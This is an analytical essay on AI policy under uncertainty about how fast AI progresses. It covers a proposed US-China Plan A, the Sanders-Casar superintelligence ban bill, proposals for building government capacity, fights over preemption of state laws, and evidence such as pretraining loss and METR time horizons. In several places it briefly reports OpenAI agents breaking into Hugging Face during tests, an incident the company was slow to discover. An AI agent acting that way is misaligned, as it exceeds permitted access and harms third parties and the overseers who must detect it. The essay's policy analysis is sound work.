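Both countries would let AI keep improving, up to a limit they raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Companies would have to publish their research so others could catch up. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built under it so nobody could restart the race with far more computing power.

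The planners don't want to go much slower than this because arms control treaties tend to break down and, by their calculation, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous in a little over a decade. An estimate in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance of such a project building AI that outperforms experts, undetected, before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance of the deal dissolving or badly degrading by then at about 50%. On those figures, politics is a greater threat to the plan than hidden chips. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

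### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a blunter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, justifies the bill partly by the OpenAI incident, which it says the company took nearly two weeks to discover.

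*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

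The drafting leaves large gaps. The ban might cover systems that companies already sell, depending on how many tasks count as a "broad range". The pause has no end date, so it could become permanent if Congress never funded the department. A fixed limit on training operations would restrict capabilities less each year, because the feedback loop gets more capability out of the same amount of computing.

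Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed Sanders's bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump describes AI as a race that the US must win.

### Could any of this happen?

Some critics of the bill object to pausing in the US without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't address China. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. He now favours regulating in the US first and then inviting China to do the same.

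Plan A faces a harder version of the problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, even a sympathetic employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls complete openness about research "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets.

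Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that political limits can change quickly. In January 2020, few people would have believed that months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in cash payments were coming. This is a good reason to write a plan before a crisis. It is a weaker answer to Friedman, because a shared scare could make both governments want a deal but still leave them unable to agree on what each would give up.

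### If growth turns out to be gradual

Many critics don't expect superintelligence soon, so they see the whole programme as an expensive response to a danger that isn't there. Mowshowitz, who does expect it soon, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if they were right. The software developer Vitalik Buterin, whom he quotes at length, can't tell which side is right. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more open to a slowdown if they occurred. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement.

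The planners' main reply is that the strong measures would come later. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says nobody expects them before the danger is much clearer, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and that until then supporters should take cheap, reversible steps. The team estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, so there would be little to regret if growth proved gradual. But if the first signs may stay hidden inside a company, as claimed, a government can't wait for clear danger unless it first has some way of seeing it. This defence doesn't apply to the Sanders-Casar bill, because its pause begins immediately. Casar points out that the bill would not pause all AI and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but it could still delay some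 of them.

### Who would control the controls?

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, accepts that the planners mean well but calls their proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism". He wants power spread among companies and governments, and thinks joint state control of computing would concentrate it.

Alexander compares the chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and submit to inspection, while most people notice nothing. The chip rules would cover specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, but not existing phones or laptops. He also argues that the race itself concentrates power, since one company or government could end up far ahead of everyone else. The planners predict that under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing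 power by 2035.

Alexander concedes one real loss of freedom. After 2030, the plan would stop companies from training new open-weight models. The plan tries to make up for this by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so that anyone with enough chips could build something comparable. Alexander is less confident than the planners that this would work. He writes that a government with worse motives could adopt the ban on open models without the publication requirement.

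## The case for building government capacity before the pace is known

A government that plans for gradual growth and one that plans for abrupt growth both need engineers, reliable information from companies, and laws that let officials act on it. Winter and Bullock, who work at the legal research organisation LawAI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build these things now and put off most decisions about how strictly to regulate. They start from four assumptions:

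1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
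4. Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, so they address readers who already accept it. Their argument depends most on the long lead time. If a government could hire experts and write rules in a few weeks, it would lose little by waiting for better evidence.

### What they would build

The first step is to collect information from AI companies. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make a company publish information, from reporting requirements, which make it give information to an agency in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's claims, while a confidential report can go into more detail without exposing trade secrets. An agency that starts early learns how to store and analyse reports before they become urgent. Later, auditors would check whether a company's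 safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's law on advanced AI protects disclosures about catastrophic risks only if they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The broader protection matters because a dangerous release can be legal. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws; a company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law.

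Greater government capacity would also let agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. But voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures, and the US Supreme Court has been limiting how much power Congress can give agencies.

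The rest of the programme includes government testing of models, better recruitment, channels for sharing information with allies, and security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. A theft would take away the option of delaying a dangerous model's release. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

### Who pays

Winter and Bullock say the programme would cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. They point to a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. This description slightly understates the work, since the emails would have contained safety test results and details of security measures, but the companies were already doing much of it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits would be more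 of a burden.

The "radical" part of the proposal is the budget. Governments would spend almost unlimited money and political effort on preparation, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. This argument is too broad. It would support nearly any project that someone called preparation, and it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between a hundred more engineers and a secure testing centre.

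Money doesn't guarantee lasting capacity either. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the federal centre that tests AI models a basis in law, and the centre's recent history supports them. It has had three names, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

Winter and Bullock accept that most of the programme would turn out to be redundant if AI progress levels off. That would waste public money, but the loss would probably be small compared with the losses from a mistaken ban. They also accept that preparation might not be enough if transformative AI were imminent. Capacity takes years to build, so most of it would be unfinished if growth turned abrupt next year. The strategy is therefore best suited to a scenario in which governments have at least a few years'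 notice.

### Federal override of state laws

Winter and Bullock also want Congress to hold off on a broad override, or preemption, of state AI laws. In June 2025 the House and Senate were considering a budget bill, one version of which would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead, because companies offer the same models in every state and few states could handle confidential reports securely. But they object to Congress overriding state laws before it has settled on a national rule or decided that there should be none. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably not repeal an override, and it might never pass federal rules to replace the state ones. If it waits, it can still override state laws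 later. They say that with new technologies, the US has always made that decision before overriding state laws.

The same gridlock counts against waiting, because a Congress that can't repeal an override may also fail to pass one when state laws do conflict. Winter and Bullock admit that their step-by-step approach would be hard to carry out, but they respond that Congress usually passes an override in the same bill as the federal rules that replace state law.

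Industry groups think waiting would be expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Part of that sum is extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, so the estimate depends on how much state laws would slow AI development. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock still considered the danger of a burdensome patchwork of state laws almost purely hypothetical.

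The White House has tried to override state laws without a statute. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes how technology companies apparently failed to get an override into a defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason for the rewrite, but a state can evidently lose regulatory options without a vote in Congress.

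In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state AI laws and a plan to write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Winter and Bullock might prefer this to the 2025 moratorium because it is much narrower. But it covers the tools they most want governments to have, and states could not add to the federal versions if those proved too weak.

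In November, Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. That would keep more options open, although companies would still face different rules in different states and someone would have to decide which laws were stricter. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so the idea has better prospects than it did in June, but Trump could still veto it.

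### Twenty options for Europe

CFG's *AI Preparedness* is a more systematic search for policies that would work in several futures. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a think tank that advises European governments. It described five futures:

- **Plateau:** progress slows and open-weight models spread.
- **Big AI:** progress continues at its present pace, and a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete for the lead.
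- **Diplomacy:** an accident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments to the negotiating table.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

Plateau and Takeoff differ mainly in pace, while the other three are more about markets and politics. An option that does well in all five has therefore not been tested at five different paces.

CFG began with more than forty options, mostly from its scenarios and a report it had co-written. Seven of its staff independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well it would work in each future. They also said how confident they were in recommending each option and picked their ten favourites. CFG then cut the list to twenty.

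Only about five of the twenty policies directly concern AI oversight or safety. They are hiring AI experts into government, funding safety science, making models harder to misuse, promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI abroad, and developing equipment to verify international agreements. Another six are general economic reforms: unified capital markets, a single EU-wide legal regime for companies, agile research agencies, taxes that would still bring in revenue if jobs were lost to AI, less dependence on imported energy and materials, and simpler digital regulation. Most of the others would strengthen Europe's AI industry, defences or alliances, for example through more data centres, AI-powered cyber defence and a large public research laboratory modelled on CERN. A European government might want all twenty, but it could carry out most of them without learning anything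 about what happens inside AI companies.

This kind of scoring shows where informed people agree and makes them think about futures they consider unlikely. It can't show how much harm an option would prevent. CFG didn't estimate losses, so the scores don't measure regret, and an option that helps in all five futures could still be far from the best choice in each. Seven colleagues using the same scenarios may also share blind spots. CFG calls the scores indicative rather than precise, and its study reports the results inconsistently. The summary and the conclusion each name six "very urgent" options, but only four appear in both. The summary includes hiring experts and making models harder to misuse, while the conclusion lists simpler regulation and a stronger position in chips instead.

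CFG's staff scored the options one at a time, but the study warns governments against adopting only some of them, because the options depend on one another and a partial programme may not deliver even partial results. If that is right, the package is only as robust as its hardest part. CFG rates unified capital markets as very urgent, very difficult and low in political feasibility.

### The joint statement of November 2025

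The joint essay in Asterisk brought together people who disagree sharply about the speed of AI progress. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027 that the companies building the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and at the end of training. Both want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. Both oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, even though Narayanan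 and Kapoor expect real-world bottlenecks to prevent it.

The essay doesn't say what a government should do if it finds one. It also leaves out licensing, limits on training, chip controls and open-weight models, the subjects that divide the two camps. It doesn't name an agency to receive the companies' information or a penalty for withholding it.

One of the authors' shared forecasts has already failed. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central hypothesis in theoretical computer science. The authors also described near-term AI as mostly a tool that couldn't work alone for long, which looks dated now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Their forecast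 that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029 could still prove right.

Most of the policy agreement didn't depend on these forecasts. The authors wrote that transparency would help even if AI never matched the best human workers, and faster progress makes early information more valuable. Their support for spreading AI through the economy depends more on the forecasts, because they expected that spread to be gradual. They also agreed that society should develop ways to control AI besides training it to have the right aims. But the AI 2027 authors expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so for them this advice is useful only until then.

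### Agreement without shared reasons

In constitutional law, an incompletely theorised agreement is one in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Such agreements make sense when a practical question is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, which fairly describes the argument about AI's pace.

The weakness of such agreements is that nobody knows in advance where they stop. Suppose both camps support whistleblower protection, one because it helps companies fix faulty products and the other because it might give a government grounds to halt a training run. They could work together for years and then split over the first alarming report. The parties might also settle on a phrase such as "responsible development", which obliges nobody to do anything. The joint essay is reasonably specific about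 audits but vaguer about what government experts would do.

In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful control as they live alongside it, and only if the world's powers are stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. People with opposite forecasts could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether to allow an open-weight release.

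"Keeping options open" can also mean different things. For Winter and Bullock it mostly means information, expertise and flexible rules. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also aims to maximise decision-makers' long-term options whatever course AI takes, but its programme includes developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces. Developing these could cost far more than a reporting office, and rivals might see it as a threat.

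### Permissionless innovation and strict precaution

Supporters of permissionless innovation, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone. Londono (2026) takes a related position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute. He hopes the threat of a presidential veto will steer the new Congress towards light regulation.

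Winter and Bullock share much of this suspicion of early rules, but think it rests on the unstated assumption that AI will never become very powerful. Few people would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI reaches comparable military importance, governments will step in, and a government that knows nothing about the technology is more likely to do so clumsily. This is a good answer to someone who accepts that transformative AI is possible. Readers who doubt that will see a capacity-building programme as a waste of money, and Winter and Bullock offer no evidence about AI's future to change their minds.

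Others would leave much of the work to private bodies that set standards and check whether companies meet them. Winter and Bullock like the flexibility of this approach, but note that the leading proposals still need a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones.

Strict precaution would prohibit advanced AI until its developers proved it safe. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that AI might prevent catastrophes such as pandemics as well as cause them. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak support because they define transformative AI as comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or larger, so we can learn little about it from the record of ordinary inventions.

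Winter and Bullock's practical argument is better. They saw no realistic chance of a treaty banning advanced AI in the near future, whereas California and New York have passed transparency laws. Someone who wants a ban can support reporting and audits in the meantime, and enforcing the ban would require both. But a supporter of precaution could fairly worry that politicians will pass the easy measures and then consider the problem solved.

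### Would governments overuse their new capacity?

A government that has an AI agency may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock propose oversight by elected politicians as the main safeguard against this. They also point out that reporting rules, whistleblower protection and expert staff don't by themselves give officials the power to shut anything down.

That is true, but information makes other powers easier to use, including existing ones. New capacity can also serve a purpose its supporters did not intend. For example, the Justice Department's new AI task force has legal expertise in AI, and its job is to remove state rules.

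An unprepared government may overreact too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants advised the US government after someone had developed AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal processes. These exercises are only weak evidence of what real officials would do, but they suggest that people who feel they have no time can act drastically. Better information might give officials more time or show them that they have more than they feared.

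### Does agreement favour weak measures?

A measure that everyone accepts may not change much. CFG chose measures partly for their acceptability, deliberately favouring politically feasible options over those suited to a single future. An emergency shutdown plan that mattered only in Takeoff would probably not have made the list, however much harm it could prevent there. In Congress, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan had sponsors from both parties, but a safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

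The measures people agree on mostly help a government notice a change. In the earlier example of a twelve-month response, capability grew eightfold before the authority acted. If better reporting cut the time to notice the change from four months to one, capability would still grow about 4.8 times, so a rule that fails once capability has grown fourfold would come too late. If the authority also cut its decision time from six months to three, capability would grow only about 2.8 times and the rule would work.

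To speed up the decision, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of possible crises, and that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans before a crisis, so that they weren't first seriously discussed during one. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to follow their plans.

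Mengesha expects companies to resist, because firm plans limit their freedom and the benefits go mostly to other people. A company could also protect its money by promising to act only in extreme circumstances. To discourage this, Mengesha proposes that the authority score each plan and give companies with better plans advantages such as access to public computing or government contracts.

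## Evidence on how fast AI is changing

AI capabilities grew very fast in 2025 and 2026, mostly smoothly but with a few jumps when companies adopted new training methods. People outside the companies learned of these changes only after a delay, which matters because even an authority that decides quickly has to notice a change before it can respond. At work, AI still helped with only a small share of tasks. It is still unclear how much of the recent speed comes from AI improving AI.

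### Pretraining loss

The most dramatic figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

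loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

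The figure of seven is less certain than the acceleration itself. Less than a year of data follows the break, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the chart doesn't correct for that change, the slow early slope and the ratio could both be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects another distortion, because newer models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this on open-weight models and found that testing on web text instead changed little.

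OpenAI may also have been catching up. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) recalls that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the earlier slope is unusually flat and the later one unusually steep. Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and its acceleration in 2026 is less clear.

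Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's curve, and Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Using 19 open-weight models, Ivanov estimates that scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, about half the pace at which the best open-weight models improved. So OpenAI's models improved a good deal before 2026 even though their loss was flat, and the steep fall in loss since then doesn't mean that capability as a whole is growing seven times as fast.

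### Test scores and task lengths

Techkoll reports that both the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's own index, which each combine many tests, show no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that improvements in this ability kept scores rising while loss stayed flat.

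The indices do show an earlier break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was two straight lines, the second two to three times as steep as the first, with a one-off jump between them in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before 2024.

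METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the leading models has doubled about every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

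Most of these tests cover coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks that models did badly. The models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

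AI also looks less capable in ordinary work inside AI companies than the trend in test scores suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the lengths implied by test scores were 33 times those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times those Google saw. The gap widened between June and October. Naam estimated the implied lengths from index scores, and four months is a short period, but this is good evidence that test scores overstate what AI can do in messy research work.

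### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's work on research probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

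The claim that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed is easier to accept than the claim that coding agents caused it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The usual explanation for that speed-up is large-scale reinforcement learning. If Anthropic adopted the method later, its doubling could have the same cause. The leading edge of the industry has sped up only once, by a factor of about two.

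Another commenter redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation, but if there was both a jump and a smaller acceleration, less of the speedup would be left to attribute to research done by AI.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a government that wanted to check the reasoning would have to ask Anthropic for the missing parts.

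### Solved problems and missed forecasts

Progress in mathematics was much faster than almost anyone expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. However, mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer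 can often check it.

Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

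Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. The same group did well on several other tests but underestimated the score on Cybench by 20 percentage points. Cybench tests hacking skills, so this error matters most to a security agency.

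Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or return to its old rate, so Todd often forecast something in between. Those forecasts missed because the faster trend continued. Todd did correctly expect few visible effects on GDP and employment by now.

### Use at work

AI's use at work is spreading too, but from a low base. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

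METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, while newer ones sped developers up. But a large gain in AI's coding ability may add much less to the output of finished software, even if no one resists the technology. If writing and debugging code was about a third of a programmer's job, as Narayanan estimates, then by Amdahl's law an AI that tripled the speed of that part would make the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast.

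AI capabilities can grow quickly even while adoption is slow. Adoption figures are useful to an employment ministry, but they would badly mislead a cyber agency. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a company's own tests, without any business having to adopt them first.

### Telling a steep curve from the start of a jump

Very different futures can look nearly the same at first. The table shows three hypothetical curves that all start at 1. The first levels off at 100, the second doubles every four months, and in the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

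| Month | Levels off | Doubles every 4 months | Doublings get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | about 420 |
| 36 | 84 | 512 | about 3.8 million |

At month eight, the highest figure is only about 12% above the lowest. The 10% change in doubling time that separates the second and third curves is about as large as the changes ErnestScribbler got by analysing METR's data differently. By month 24 the curves would be easy to tell apart, but the third would already be more than six times as high as the second. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with real data, where several curves fitted each measure nearly as well as the best one. In February, Ge (2026) used this kind of ambiguity in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* to argue that growth may soon start to slow. The measures published since then have kept rising,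 but a curve that later slows would also rise steeply until its turning point.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Most of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown three- or fourfold. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, and another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

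Steady growth can also look like a jump when it crosses a threshold. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier ones, yet suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. The statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how this happens. A model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

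1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. With a set at 1, raising ability from three points below the difficulty to three points above takes the chance of success from 5% to 95%. If many famous problems have similar difficulty, steady improvement could solve them in a rush. The wave of proofs in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a jump in underlying ability.

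Results in 2027 could help distinguish between the rival explanations. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of pretraining research, its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. If AI is increasingly doing the research, loss should keep falling fast or fall faster. A second speed-up at Anthropic, without a new training method or a large increase in chips, would be hard to explain except by AI improving AI. Shorter doubling times on several measures at once, including open-ended research that no computer can mark, would strengthen the case for planning for abrupt growth.

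Planning for gradual growth would make more sense if Naam's gap kept widening, or if models kept failing at judgement while their scores on checkable tasks rose. Slow adoption alone would not support it, because Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents expect that too. The case for building capacity is strongest if growth stays fast but steady, since governments would then have a reason to prepare and a few years to do it. None of these signs would give much warning of an abrupt jump in capabilities.

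These figures also help only if people see them early. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until late November, when OpenAI chose to publish it. At METR's doubling time of four months, the length of task a model could handle would have grown by a factor of about 4.8 over those nine months. A rule that works only until capability has grown fourfold would have failed before an agency relying on the published figures had reason to act.

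## Compute reporting

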